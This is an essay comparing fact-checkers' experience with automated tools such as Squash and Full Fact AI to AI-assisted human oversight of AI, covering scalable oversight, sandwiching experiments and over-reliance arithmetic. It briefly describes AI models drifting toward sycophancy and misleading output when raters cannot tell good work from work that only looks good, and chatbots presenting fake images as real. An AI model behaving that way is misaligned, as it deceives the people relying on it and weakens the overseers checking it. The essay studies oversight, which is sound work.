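# What fact-checkers' use of automated tools suggests about AI-assisted human oversight of AI

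## What fact-checkers do and what human overseers of AI are asked to do

Fact-checkers test published claims against evidence and publish their findings with reasons. Some work in teams at broadcasters and newspapers, and others work for independent organisations that do little else, such as Full Fact in Britain and PolitiFact in the United States. The Duke Reporters' Lab listed 305 active fact-checking organisations when *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the software available to them. Since the mid-2010s, fact-checkers have worked with programs that find claims, look up earlier checks or propose a verdict. They have adopted some of these programs, rejected others, and sometimes trusted them too much.

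People who supervise advanced AI systems are moving into a similar position. Developers train and test their models partly on human judgments of the models' output. As that output gets harder to judge, researchers have proposed giving the human judges AI assistants, a line of work usually called scalable oversight. Newsrooms have about a decade's experience of fact-checking with fallible automated tools, but how far that experience applies to AI oversight is an open question. Much of the newsroom evidence comes from interviews and surveys, in which people describe what they do, and it deserves different weight from experiments that measure behaviour.

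### One fact-check from start to finish

Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues (2023), in *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support*, interviewed eight people at Full Fact and a large British news organisation in late 2021. One fact-checker described a well-known author's claim, in a weekly magazine, that vaccines could not stop the coronavirus spreading.

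The team first decides whether a claim is worth checking. Editors described three considerations: how far the claim has spread, how much harm it could do, and whether a published check would only give it more publicity. The magazine article probably had few readers, but the fact-checker thought its claim was worth checking because the author had built a careful argument from data and anyone who believed it could come to real harm. At this stage, claim detection software can pick out checkable statements that may be worth checking. ClaimBuster, the first such system, sorted sentences into those that stated no fact, those that stated an unimportant one, and those worth checking. Nakov and colleagues point out that sorting well is hard because fact-checkers leave many worthy claims unchecked for lack of time, so their past choices are a poor guide to what deserves checking.

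Someone may also have checked the claim already. Politicians repeat themselves (Donald Trump made one false claim more than 80 times), and when a subject is unfamiliar, the fact-checkers whom Procter and colleagues interviewed often start from one of their own earlier articles. Claim-matching software finds earlier fact-checks of the same or a similar claim. It has to recognise paraphrases, and its users have to check the date, since a statement about infection rates can be false one week and true the next.

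The fact-checker then had to decide what the sentence meant. The author could have meant that vaccination does not prevent every infection, which was true, or that it made no difference to the spread, which the fact-checker could show to be false. The fact-checker chose the second reading from the context of the article. The rest of the check depended on that choice, and colleagues have "a lot of detailed conversations like that".

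Full Fact gets its evidence mainly from published documents and statistics, and calls an expert when the topic is technical or new to the team. The news organisation nearly always calls experts, preferably several, to protect its reputation for impartiality. Fact-checkers also need to check the experts. One interviewee recalled a group whose name suggested concern for the climate but which turned out to be a coalition of coal producers. Search, transcription and translation tools can speed all this up.

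The verdict is the judgment that a claim is true, false or something in between. Software can reach a verdict on its own for some claims, mainly numerical ones with an official source, such as a statement that global electricity demand grew by 3% in 2017. Many other claims are hard to label simply as true or false. In another case from the interviews, television presenters said that 90% of people in hospital with Covid were unvaccinated. The real figure was about 36%, but the presenters were right about their larger point, that vaccination greatly lowers the risk of hospitalization. Most fact-checkers have doubted that machines will take over this step.

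Editing takes a lot of work. At Full Fact, a reviewer repeats nearly all of the writer's research, at least three people work on every article, and a complicated one may involve eight or ten. The writing has to be neutral and show the evidence so that readers can make up their own minds. Under the International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles, signatories are expected to publicly correct any mistakes that get through.

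### Why AI developers use human judges, and why the judges need help

A language model that has only learned to predict text does not reliably behave as its developers want. For some tasks, a program can check the model's answers, and developers can train the model directly on the results. For many others, they rely on human raters, who compare two responses to the same request and say which is better. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjust the first model so that its responses score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers also use human ratings to test a finished model or monitor it in use.

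The method depends on judging work being easier than producing it, but for some tasks judging is also too hard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that one such contract did what the client wanted, and training requires many ratings. Raters who cannot tell good work from work that only looks good will reward work that looks good. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) lists misleading information and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) among the likely results.

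The term "scalable oversight" has shifted a little in meaning. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as making effective use of limited human supervision. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues emphasized supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. Google DeepMind's researchers prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also mean just handling a large number of items.

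The proposed remedy is to let AI do the part of the judging that people find hard. In the contract example, a second AI searches for flaws and points to a few lines. The lawyer then only has to decide whether those lines contain a real flaw, which may take minutes. Shah and colleagues' target for such help is that the person's feedback should be as good as if they understood all the system's reasons for its output and had unlimited time to reflect. In some proposals, an AI critic lists faults. In debate, two AIs argue against each other before the judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes another family of methods, in which people check small pieces of a hard task and a procedure combines their answers into a judgment of the whole. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there is no documented case of a leading AI company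 using such protocols in production, so the evidence comes from experiments.

The standard way to experiment on supervising a system that nobody can check is "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the model, and the experts only mark the results at the end. Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of experts. Participants who could question an unreliable chat assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial was small, with five people on each of two tasks, and the researchers left out one person from each group who had outscored the model without help.

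The two jobs look broadly similar. A fact-checker must decide whether a claim is accurate, often when the person who made it knows the subject better. A human overseer must make much the same decision about an AI system's output. Both have more items than they have time to check. Both can use software that picks out items to review, finds evidence or suggests an answer, but that software is sometimes wrong. The person makes the final judgment and must decide how much to trust the software.

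### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the need for a baseline

Over-reliance means following an assistant when it is wrong and so doing worse than one would have alone. Under-reliance means sticking with a wrong answer when the assistant is right.

Researchers often use a looser definition of over-reliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, counts any acceptance of incorrect AI output as over-reliance. This includes a rater who already believes a false sentence, sees that the assistant rates it true, and marks it true, even though the assistant didn't change the rater's answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, see an ethical difference between a person whom AI advice led into an error and a person who could not have solved the problem anyway. The field has not settled on one usage, so findings about "over-reliance"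 may not be comparable across studies. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten judged reliance only by whether people's final answers followed right and wrong advice, ten took people's initial answers into account, and two used a third scheme.

The stricter definition requires a record of what people do without help, which researchers commonly get in two ways. They can ask each participant for an answer, show the AI's advice, and then ask again. This shows who changed their mind and in which direction. But Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people may stick to their first answer, and that in many workplaces nobody answers independently before seeing the AI's answer. Researchers can instead have a separate group do the same items unaided, as Jain and colleagues did.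 This design is closer to ordinary work and shows whether the assistant did harm on average, but not which individuals it misled.

Both designs also need an answer key to sort the assistant's advice into right and wrong. Jain and colleagues used "golden labels" from specially trained raters, and they expect such labels to become harder to collect as AI improves. For some subjects, such as moral reasoning, a good key may not exist even now. Two careful people would also write different keys for the vaccine claim if they read the sentence differently.

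### The arithmetic of assisted accuracy

Let p be how often the assistant is right. The judge's overall score is then a weighted average of two others:

assisted accuracy = p × (accuracy when the assistant is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when it is wrong)

An invented example shows what the total can hide. A judge alone is right 70% of the time. The judge then gets an assistant that is right 90% of the time, and with its help scores 90% on the items where it is right and 40% on the items where it is wrong. So the total is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85. Suppose too that the judge's unaided 70% applies equally to both kinds of item. For a thousand items, the numbers of correct answers are these:

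| | Items | Judge alone | Judge with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 900 | 630 | 810 | 900 |
| Assistant wrong | 100 | 70 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 850 | 900 |

The assistant has raised the judge's score by 15 points, but the judge now catches only 40 of the assistant's errors, down from 70, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. The loss barely affects the total because, with p at 90%, a one-point gain in the first row offsets a nine-point loss in the second. Even if the judge had caught no errors, the total would have been 81%, well above 70%. This is awkward for oversight, since the human is the only safeguard left in the second-row cases. If the judge's ratings are used for training, the mistakes the judge missed will enter the training data too.

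The assumption that the judge scores 70% unaided matters because items that fool an assistant may also be hard for people. If the judge alone got only 40 of those 100 items right, the assisted score of 40% would not be evidence of over-reliance, since the assistant would not have lowered the judge's accuracy. Researchers therefore need unaided scores on the same items, split by whether the assistant was right, as well as an overall baseline. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports such a split for 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. One form of help, which showed people the model's answers, raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain could easily be chance. The paper treats this difference as a sign of over-reliance. It is not one by the strict definition, because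 participants did no worse on the model's errors than people working alone.

Accuracy can also rise without better judgment. Schoeffer and colleagues work through yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right 70% of the time. A person who follows half of its recommendations, without knowing which are correct, should score 50%. That score would rise to 60% if the person followed only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct, or if the person followed 90% and was wrong in every override. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found something close to the second pattern in an experiment with 240 people who judged used-car prices. Some participants could see that the AI's assessment of the photographs agreed with its assessment of the specifications. They followed its advice more often but became no better at spotting its errors, and the researchers had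 set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

People and AI achieve complementarity when they are more accurate together than either is alone. The invented judge doesn't achieve this, scoring 85% against the assistant's 90%, because the judge corrected 40 of the assistant's errors but changed 90 of its correct answers to wrong ones, as the table shows. To be more accurate than the assistant while correcting the same 40 errors, the judge would have to change fewer than 40 correct answers to wrong ones.

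Real teams of a person and an AI tend to do better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, the teams outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations and fell short of the better of person and AI by 0.35. Results varied widely between experiments, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the analysis, with only small checks by the researchers. Still, the same three researchers found this pattern in 2024 for mostly older kinds of AI. The shortfall is the less certain figure because it rests on only 171 of the results, as most of the experiments did not record how well the AI did by itself.

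## Squash: automatic fact-checks shown during live speeches

Squash was an experimental program that put fact-checks on screen while a politician was still speaking. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre, developed it from 2017 to 2021. Squash searched for a fact-check that journalists had already published on a claim similar to the politician's, and displayed a summary. It did not judge claims itself. The team first ran it without a human editor and then added one, so it is a useful early example of what a reviewer can do for an unreliable tool.

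In *The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform*, Adair (2021) traces the idea to readers of PolitiFact who wanted to see its ratings pop up on live television. Adair founded PolitiFact in 2007 and later directed the Duke lab with Mark Stencel. Stencel told Larraz, Salaverría and Serrano-Puche (2024), in *Fact-checking automation*, that major speeches and debates are many people's only direct contact with politics. If the lab could intercept falsehoods there, fewer people would absorb them.

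The project depended on ClaimReview, a tagging system that Duke developed with Google and others. Fact-checkers add a short piece of code to an article to record the claim, who made it, when, and how they rated it. The code lets search engines recognise the article as a fact-check, and it let the lab gather thousands of fact-checks from different publishers into one database. Since politicians repeat themselves, the team expected many claims in a new speech to already be in the database.

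### From speech to screen

Squash sent short clips of audio to Google Cloud, which turned them into text. ClaimBuster, the claim detection system from the University of Texas at Arlington, then scored each sentence from 0 to 1 for how likely a fact-checker would be to want to check it. *The human touch in automated fact-checking* (Adair, Stencel and colleagues, 2019) explains that ClaimBuster's developers trained it on transcripts of US presidential debates from 1960 to 2012, in which students and other volunteers had marked the checkable sentences. Filtering out low-scoring sentences saved a great deal of computing.

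A search engine compared the remaining sentences with the database. In most tests, the team used off-the-shelf search software and added a list of synonyms. When the search engine found a match, a summary of the old fact-check appeared on screen for 15 seconds.

*Data & Technology for Fact-Checking* (2019), a student poster by Ahlawat, Cheng and colleagues, reports results for each step on Donald Trump's 2018 State of the Union address. Google's software transcribed 370 of 395 sentences well. ClaimBuster kept 199 as candidates, and the search found matches for 30 in a database of more than 19,000 fact-checks. In EdScoop's *Duke U. pits fact-checking apps against Trump's State of the Union speech* (2019), Jun Yang, a computer scientist who co-led the student team, said that an error in one step could affect the others.

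### Wrong matches and long silences

Some errors began with the transcription. At the 2020 Democratic convention, former Iowa governor Tom Vilsack spoke of "the powerful storm that swept through Iowa last week". Google's software transcribed this as "Armpit sweat through the last week", so the filter and the search ran on the wrong sentence.

The search produced Squash's best-known bad match during Trump's 2019 State of the Union address. When Trump celebrated "50 years since brave young pilots" flew to the moon, Squash displayed a Washington Post fact-check about how long it takes to get a permit to build a road, because both texts contained the word "years". The software sometimes gave great weight to a single word or number that had little to do with the claim. According to Larraz and colleagues, it also had trouble recognising the same claim in different words, so it could miss good matches.

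That speech was Squash's first live test. Adair (2019), in *During State of the Union, a failure…and a glimpse of Squash*, counted 20 pop-ups, six of them "in the ballpark". At the next year's address, Squash showed 14 relevant fact-checks and 20 irrelevant ones, according to *Squash report card* (Adair, 2020). The relevant share rose from 30% to 41%, but the samples were small and the developers judged relevance themselves. The student poster reported matching accuracy of 65–80%, well above either live result, but does not explain how the team measured it. The tests may have been easier.

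At other times Squash showed almost nothing. During a news conference by President Joe Biden, it found two matches in more than an hour. Christopher Guess, the lab's lead technologist, assured Adair that the program was working properly; fact-checkers hadn't published anything close to what Biden was saying. Adair and Stencel's *A lesson in automated journalism* (Nieman Lab, 2020) reports that a speech by Trump could produce several dozen matches, while one by Andrew Yang, a candidate in the 2020 Democratic primaries, could produce none.

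The database was large but had too few relevant fact-checks. Around the time of the 2020 conventions, Guess told Poynter, a journalism institute, that it held roughly 60,000 claims, only about a third of them relevant to American politics. In a later talk covered by Poynter (2021), he said variety mattered as much as size, since 100 fact-checks on capital gains tax are little use when a politician talks about something else. Guess and the project manager, Erica Ryan, estimated that Squash needed dozens of fact-checks on a single candidate, across many topics. State and local politicians rarely had that many, so the lab could not use Squash at their events.

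### Why the label became "Related fact-check"

Even a good match could mislead, because the rating was for an earlier statement. In the 2019 address, Trump said that nearly 5 million Americans had been lifted off food stamps. Squash found an August 2018 PolitiFact article that had judged a claim of almost 3.9 million to be close. The students classed this as an uncertain match because the figure and the date had changed. The old rating did not settle whether the new claim was right, but a viewer who saw only the rating might think it did.

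The team therefore labelled the pop-ups "Related fact-check". Stencel described the distinction as "a big mental leap for viewers". Mahone (2020), in *Pop-up fact-checking moves online*, concluded from user surveys and interviews that a separate guide would not be enough and that the display itself needed repeated reminders of what people were looking at. She still did not know how viewers would react when a politician said something true and the pop-up showed a fact-check of a similar but false claim.

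The label also didn't show which statement had triggered the pop-up. A candidate might make two more factual claims in the 15 seconds that a summary stayed on screen. In a debate, a "False" rating on immigration might refer to what Biden had said or to Trump's reply. People who tried the design wanted to pause the video and read the full article, which ordinary television did not allow, and the team moved the display to the web.

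### Gardener and the cost of review

After the 2020 address, the lab decided to have a person review the search results before anything appeared on screen. Guess's team built Gardener, an editing tool that showed an editor three possible fact-checks for a claim. The editor could choose the best one or reject them all.

Rejecting a bad match took little effort. The editor had just heard the politician and could read what the old fact-check was about, so it took no research to see that a moon landing has nothing to do with road permits. The editor also didn't have to work out whether the old claim was true, because journalists had already done that. Reviewing a new article at Full Fact takes far more work. Near misses such as the food stamp claim must have been harder to judge than obvious mismatches, since the editor had to decide during the speech whether a different number or date mattered.

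Gardener probably slowed Squash somewhat. Larraz and colleagues note that asking a journalist to choose may make the result less immediate, but they don't report a measured delay. Even a few seconds could matter, because viewers already had trouble connecting a pop-up with the right statement.

Adair wrote that the tool "helps a lot", though he gave no before-and-after figures. As a rough guide, a perfect editor using it during the 2020 address would have removed all 20 irrelevant pop-ups and kept the 14 relevant ones. The editor might also have found the right fact-check for a few more claims, where it was second or third on the list. Guess expected to need people even if the software became much better. He said an algorithm that finds the right match 90% of the time is excellent by machine-learning standards, but one error in ten is too many in political fact-checking.

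Review was also manageable because Squash produced only 34 pop-ups in the whole 2020 address. It was less manageable with the lab's Tech & Check Alerts, daily emails that listed ClaimBuster's highest-scoring statements for journalists. During the 2018 midterm campaign, each email to national fact-checkers contained 25 statements from CNN transcripts and 25 from Twitter. A journalist could dismiss a useless statement at a glance, but most were useless, and more arrived every day.

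Adair and colleagues traced seven published fact-checks to the first three months of these emails and only four to the months that followed, although the number of recipients grew. Editors said in interviews that they paid less attention to the emails when they were busy. Angie Drobnic Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, expected three-quarters of any email to be of no interest. The lab had more success in North Carolina, where a journalist picked out promising claims and explained why they might be worth checking. That comparison covered only about seven weeks, and the lab's staff also had more personal contact with the reporters there, so the selection may not fully explain the better results. In 2019 the lab also began sending national fact-checkers a hand-picked selection, called "Best of the Bot".

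### What the editor could not see

An editor using Gardener could stop a wrong fact-check from appearing but could do little about a missing one, because the editor chose only among the articles that the search had retrieved. If Google's software garbled a claim, ClaimBuster scored it too low, or the search missed a paraphrase, the right article never reached the editor. If no journalist had checked the claim, there was no article to retrieve.

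An attentive editor might notice that Squash had offered no good suggestion for an important claim, but could not tell from that alone whether the database held nothing useful or the search had missed something. To find out, the editor would have had to search by hand, which was the work Squash was meant to save.

Much of the filtering of the 2018 address happened out of the editor's sight. ClaimBuster dropped 171 of the well-transcribed sentences, and 169 of the sentences it kept had no match. Many of these outcomes were surely correct, because speeches contain many sentences that nobody could check and claims that nobody has checked. But counting good and bad pop-ups cannot show how many were mistakes, because a program that displayed one perfect match per speech would score perfectly on that measure however many claims it missed.

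These omissions could mislead the audience as well. In 2018 the lab showed 16 people videos of State of the Union speeches with fact-checks on screen. Adair (2019) reports in *Beyond the Red Couch* that some of them assumed a statement was true if no fact-check appeared. The gaps were also uneven, because a politician whom fact-checkers had rarely covered would trigger few pop-ups no matter how many false claims he made.

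Measuring omissions requires someone to go through the speech independently of the software. Adair proposed a contest of roughly this kind, the "Aaron Sharockman challenge", named after PolitiFact's executive director. Squash would compete against a team of live fact-checkers to find and display relevant fact-checks, and any that only the people found would count as Squash's omissions.

Guess also tried to improve the search by tagging fact-checks by subject, so that the software would look for a claim about guns among articles about guns. This required people to tag thousands of old articles, and he never got to test it at scale. Better search would not have helped with claims that nobody had checked, and Adair said those required more fact-checkers ("We need more troops").

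### Live fact-checking since Squash

Adair announced in June 2021 that the lab was wrapping up the project and that Squash was not quite ready for public use. He still presented it at a fact-checking conference a year later, according to *What is the future of automated fact-checking?* (Abels, 2022). But the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Squash* (2022) entry now lists the project as "put to rest".

Some of what Squash relied on has since weakened. Ryan (2026) reports in *2026 census* that The Washington Post, one of the three publishers whose fact-checks Squash used in its first live test, abandoned its Fact Checker column after the column's longtime writer left in July 2025. Google (2025) announced that it would drop several little-used kinds of tagged data from its search results, and Poynter (2025) reported that ClaimReview was among them. Anyone can still use the ClaimReview tags, which fact-checkers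 have added to more than 250,000 fact-checks.

Other developers have tried to get around the shortage of old fact-checks. *LiveFC* (Venktesh V and Setty, 2024) describes a system that also searches the web and scholarly articles, then gives its own verdict on each claim. In a test on the first US presidential debate of 2024, the system picked out all 30 claims that PolitiFact had checked. Compared with PolitiFact's verdicts, its own scored 87 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. On the researchers' own test data, its verdicts scored only about 74 on a similar measure.

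This is better evidence about omissions than Duke's counts of pop-ups, because PolitiFact chose its 30 claims independently. But LiveFC labelled 691 claims in that one debate, and the researchers acknowledge it picks out some unimportant ones. An editor would also have to judge whether the evidence supported each new verdict, which is harder than spotting an irrelevant article. Danish fact-checkers tried the system during the June 2024 European election, and the researchers say it caught important claims that would otherwise have been missed, but they give no figures. Setty also works for Factiverse, whose technology LiveFC uses.

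Full Fact still relies on people to listen for claims. Its *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation* (2025) describes how its editorial team covered the first televised debate of Britain's 2024 election. Everyone on the team watched, recording claims and publishing verdicts almost in real time with the help of AI tools and a large stock of notes. Because they heard the whole debate, they could catch claims that the software missed.

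## Full Fact AI: software that finds claims for people to check

Full Fact AI is a set of programs that search the media for claims worth checking. The programs show their results to fact-checkers, who decide what to investigate and publish, whereas Squash showed its results to viewers. Full Fact has worked on the programs since 2016 and now licenses them to other organisations. Dozens of newsrooms have used them, so they are a good case for studying why fact-checkers accept some kinds of automated help.

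### From broadcast to ranked list

Users choose which sources to follow, including news sites, television, radio, podcasts and social media pages. The software transcribes speech and splits all the text into sentences, about a third of a million on a typical weekday, according to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025). One classifier labels each article with topics from a list of 17, such as health or education.

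Another classifier sorts sentences by the kind of claim they make. Full Fact built it from BERT, a language model released by Google, and trained it further on its own annotated examples. It distinguishes between claims about quantities ("GDP has risen"), claims about cause and effect, and predictions. The software drops the predictions because fact-checkers cannot verify them. Full Fact says the labelling reduces hundreds of thousands of items to tens of thousands.

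The software scores the remaining claims by how likely they are to be worth a fact-checker's time, and every morning it lists the highest-scoring ones by topic. News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact checking with AI* describes a version launched in May 2025. Keyword lists first pick out subjects such as energy policy or asylum. A generative model then ranks the claims, giving priority to those that are specific, measurable and relevant to many people. In one case, the tool flagged a misreported study of prostate cancer screening. A fact-checker contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and alerted a newspaper, which also published a correction.

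Claim matching looks for repeats of claims that Full Fact has already checked. It first converts each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar sentences should have vectors pointing in similar directions. Comparing vectors alone often failed to distinguish between different people or places, so the developers added components that recognise names and parts of speech, and trained a neural network to estimate how likely two sentences are to match. They have since added a generative model, which needs fewer examples and is easier to adapt to new languages. When the software finds a repeat, a fact-checker can ask the politician or newspaper for a correction.

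### Why Full Fact does not ask a model what is true

Full Fact says it never asks its models "Is this claim true?" It asks them who is claiming what in an article, or whether two claims mean much the same thing, because those questions can be answered from the text itself. Judging whether a claim is true requires knowledge of the world and reasoning, and Full Fact wrote in February 2025 that no model could do this reliably.

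Full Fact had once planned to automate some of the checking. *Full Fact is developing two new tools for automated fact-checking* gives the example of a statement that crime is rising in London, which software could compare with official statistics. When Larraz and colleagues interviewed the team in 2023, it still described an algorithm that checked claims against statistical data. David Corney, a data scientist at Full Fact, told them that the software could indicate whether a claim was true or false, but that most claims needed a person to explain them.

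A claim can match official figures exactly and still mislead. Full Fact's first head of automation warned of this using the UK murder rate, which jumped in 2003 because that year's statistics included murders a serial killer had committed years earlier (Poynter, 2020). Software that compared a claim about rising murder with the official figures would have confirmed the claim.

Full Fact has since found more reasons for caution. In November 2025, Grok, the chatbot on X, and the AI summaries in Google Lens presented fake images as pictures of a train attack in Huntingdon. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models had given it misinformation about fake content and false claims, both before and after it published articles about them. These tests show that the errors still happen, but not how often, because Full Fact asked about material it already had reason to think was false.

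### Scoring likely harm

A newer, optional feature ranks claims by the harm they might do. It weighs how wrong a claim is, how believable it sounds and how likely it is to make people act, according to *The UK's fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections* (Nyariki, 2025).

The scoring follows a method that Peter Cunliffe-Jones, the founder of Africa Check, developed for people to use. He compared 250 claims that fact-checkers had found inaccurate or misleading, looking for differences between those that led to harm and similar ones that did not. *Fact checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) describes three questions that users ask in turn. Would the claim, if believed, give people a substantially false picture? Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm? Are those people able and motivated to act on it? The number of believers needed depends on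 the harm. A single believer attacked a Washington pizza restaurant over the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, but a damaging consumer boycott takes thousands.

In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 112 published Full Fact articles about content that AI had made or might have made. They judged that 66 of the claims had little or no potential to cause a specific harm, 24 of them because too few people believed them. If those judgments are right, a good harm score could save fact-checkers a lot of work on inconsequential claims. But the researchers had finished fact-checks and evidence of how audiences had responded, while software that ranks a new claim has to estimate what a fact-check would find and how audiences will respond.

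This seems to conflict with the rule against asking whether a claim is true, because scoring how wrong a claim is requires some estimate of its truth. Full Fact does not publish that estimate as a verdict, and a person still does the check. But a false claim that the software scores as accurate could rank so low that nobody checks it. Cunliffe-Jones says that consistency between users is a challenge, and wants independent researchers to compare the method's predictions with what happens.

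### How many organisations use it

Full Fact's published counts of its users differ, mainly because they cover different periods. Full Fact (2024) reported that 45 organisations in 26 countries had used the tools that year. The *Annual Review 2025* (2026) gives 29 organisations in 14 countries for 2025. *How we use AI in our editorial work* gives a total of over 45 organisations in 30 countries that have ever used the software. These counts are compatible, and the first two show that fewer organisations used the tools in 2025 than in 2024.

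Two other figures are harder to reconcile. In February 2025, Full Fact wrote that over 40 organisations in 30 countries were using the tools every day. That cannot be right if only 29 organisations used them at any time in 2025, so the February figure probably included earlier users. Full Fact (2025) also said the tools were used in 40 countries, which is well above its other counts, and may have confused countries with organisations.

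A count of users does not show how much they rely on a tool. The share of fact-checks that start from claims the tool finds is more informative. Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking organisation, launched Chequeabot in 2018 to search media transcripts for claims. According to Poynter's *The bots are back in town*, a 2019 article found that about one in five of Chequeado's fact-checks started from a claim the bot had detected. Journalists thought those claims worth a full investigation, which suggests the bot was useful, but they might have found some of them without it.

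Users' accounts are mostly favourable. The fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) generally liked claim detection, saying it reduced monitoring work and found claims they might have missed. In Ghana, the tools monitored ten local radio stations before the 2024 election. Over two weeks they found 12 repeats on radio, YouTube and Twitter of one false claim about how many students had benefited from free secondary schooling.

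### Why two teams built their own tools

Larraz and colleagues spent a year studying Full Fact and the Duke Reporters' Lab, observing the teams at work and conducting five long interviews with project leaders and their technical counterparts. The interviews are a good source on why the teams made their choices, but weaker evidence of how well the tools worked, because the interviewees were responsible for those tools.

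Both teams had decided against using existing software. Guess, of the Duke team, said that people who build models often have no idea how journalists work and do not ask. Full Fact tested other developers' models and found that they fell short of their advertised accuracy. Corney said that an algorithm with a reported accuracy of 90% might work only on political speech during an election campaign and be no use on ordinary Facebook pages. Researchers also often measured something other than what fact-checkers needed.

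The problem is worse when genuine matches are rare. News Machines reports that Full Fact's claim-matching software compares 10 million pairs of sentences a day and finds only dozens of genuine matches. A program that recognised every genuine match and wrongly accepted just 1% of the other pairs would be 99.5% accurate in a test with equal numbers of matches and non-matches, but in a day's monitoring it would produce about 100,000 false matches along with the few dozen real ones.

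Full Fact told the researchers that it had detected around 100 checkable claims a day before 2019 and that its tools could now review around 100,000. This thousandfold rise in volume does not show how many of the 100,000 were worth checking, how many important claims the software missed, or whether Full Fact's published work improved. The volume is also uncertain. In April 2025 Andy Dudfield, Full Fact's head of AI, spoke of "maybe half a million" checkable things a day, which is more than the total number of sentences Full Fact itself reports.

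Larraz and colleagues acknowledge that there are few measurements of how such tools affect fact-checkers' daily work. Kate Wilkinson, Full Fact's product director, told them that even people who expected the tools to save time were reluctant to slow down while they learned to use them.

### The Arab Fact-Checking Network pilot

The fullest evaluation of the tools outside Britain comes from a partnership with the Arab Fact-Checking Network between 2023 and 2025. Full Fact adapted the software to Arabic, and fact-checkers helped review its output in standard Arabic and regional dialects. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) says that more than 25 member organisations used it and 15 completed surveys before and after.

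Thirteen of the 15 said the tools had significantly sped up their work, and 13 said they could follow more media outlets. Twelve said they could now check speeches live and publish soon afterwards, which seven of them could not do before. Five made Full Fact AI their main tool for finding claims.

Full Fact was evaluating its own product, and it was looking for money to restore the service when it published the results. It relied on what users said about their work, and at least ten organisations that used the tools, which may have been less enthusiastic, are missing from the survey results. One comparison is also unclear because it may involve two different tasks. Only one organisation said beforehand that its daily media monitoring took less than an hour, while eight said afterwards that they could extract claims from interviews and speeches in under an hour.

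The survey is more convincing on live checking, since an organisation should know whether it has started doing something new. Full Fact also counted more than 145 published fact-checks that the tools had supported over four months. If 25 organisations contributed, that is about one and a half each per month. The count doesn't show how many of those fact-checks would not have been published without the tools, because there is no earlier count or similar group without the tools to compare it with.

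The users then lost access, which Full Fact attributes to Google's funding cuts in 2025. Rawan Damen, who heads the organisation that runs the network, said its fact-checkers had gone back to labour-intensive manual work. The loss of access may also explain much of the fall in Full Fact's user numbers that year. If so, the fall is not evidence that fact-checkers had rejected the software.

### Who pays for the tools

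Google News Initiative's *Scaling fact checking with Artificial Intelligence* reports that a Google fund was the first to pay for this work. At that time, Full Fact offered the tools free to fact-checkers. Research Live's *Full Fact wins Google AI grant* reports a later Google grant of $2 million over three years, shared with Africa Check, Chequeado and the Open Data Institute.

In October 2025, Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had ended its support, which had been worth over £1 million the year before. Big technology companies had provided more than a third of the charity's annual income in recent years. Full Fact's *Funders* lists a total income of £3,054,478 for 2025, so the lost support equalled about a third of that year's income.

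Few of its customers can easily make up the difference. In a survey for IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 76% of fact-checking organisations called their finances vulnerable or in crisis, and more than a third had budgets of $100,000 or less. Full Fact now charges for licences, though it offered subsidised ones to American newsrooms before the 2026 midterm elections. *Show Me the Work* also reports, from its interviews, that cost is a barrier for fact-checkers in poorer places. Adoption figures therefore partly reflect which organisations could pay or had a sponsor.

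### Does the low cost of a bad suggestion explain adoption?

One explanation for the tools' success is that fact-checkers lose little time when a suggestion is bad. They can read a sentence, see that it is trivial, and move on. The dashboard links to the original clip or post, so they can also check the wording and context quickly.

A simple calculation shows how much error this allows. Let q be the share of suggestions worth pursuing, s the time a good suggestion saves, and d the time it takes to discard a bad one. The tool saves time overall if

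q × s > (1 − q) × d

Suppose finding a good claim by hand takes 30 minutes and dismissing a bad suggestion takes 10 seconds. The tool then saves time if more than about one suggestion in 180 is good. But a tool that suggested verdicts would save no time, however often it was right, if fact-checkers had to do the whole fact-check to verify each one, unless they accepted some verdicts without checking them.

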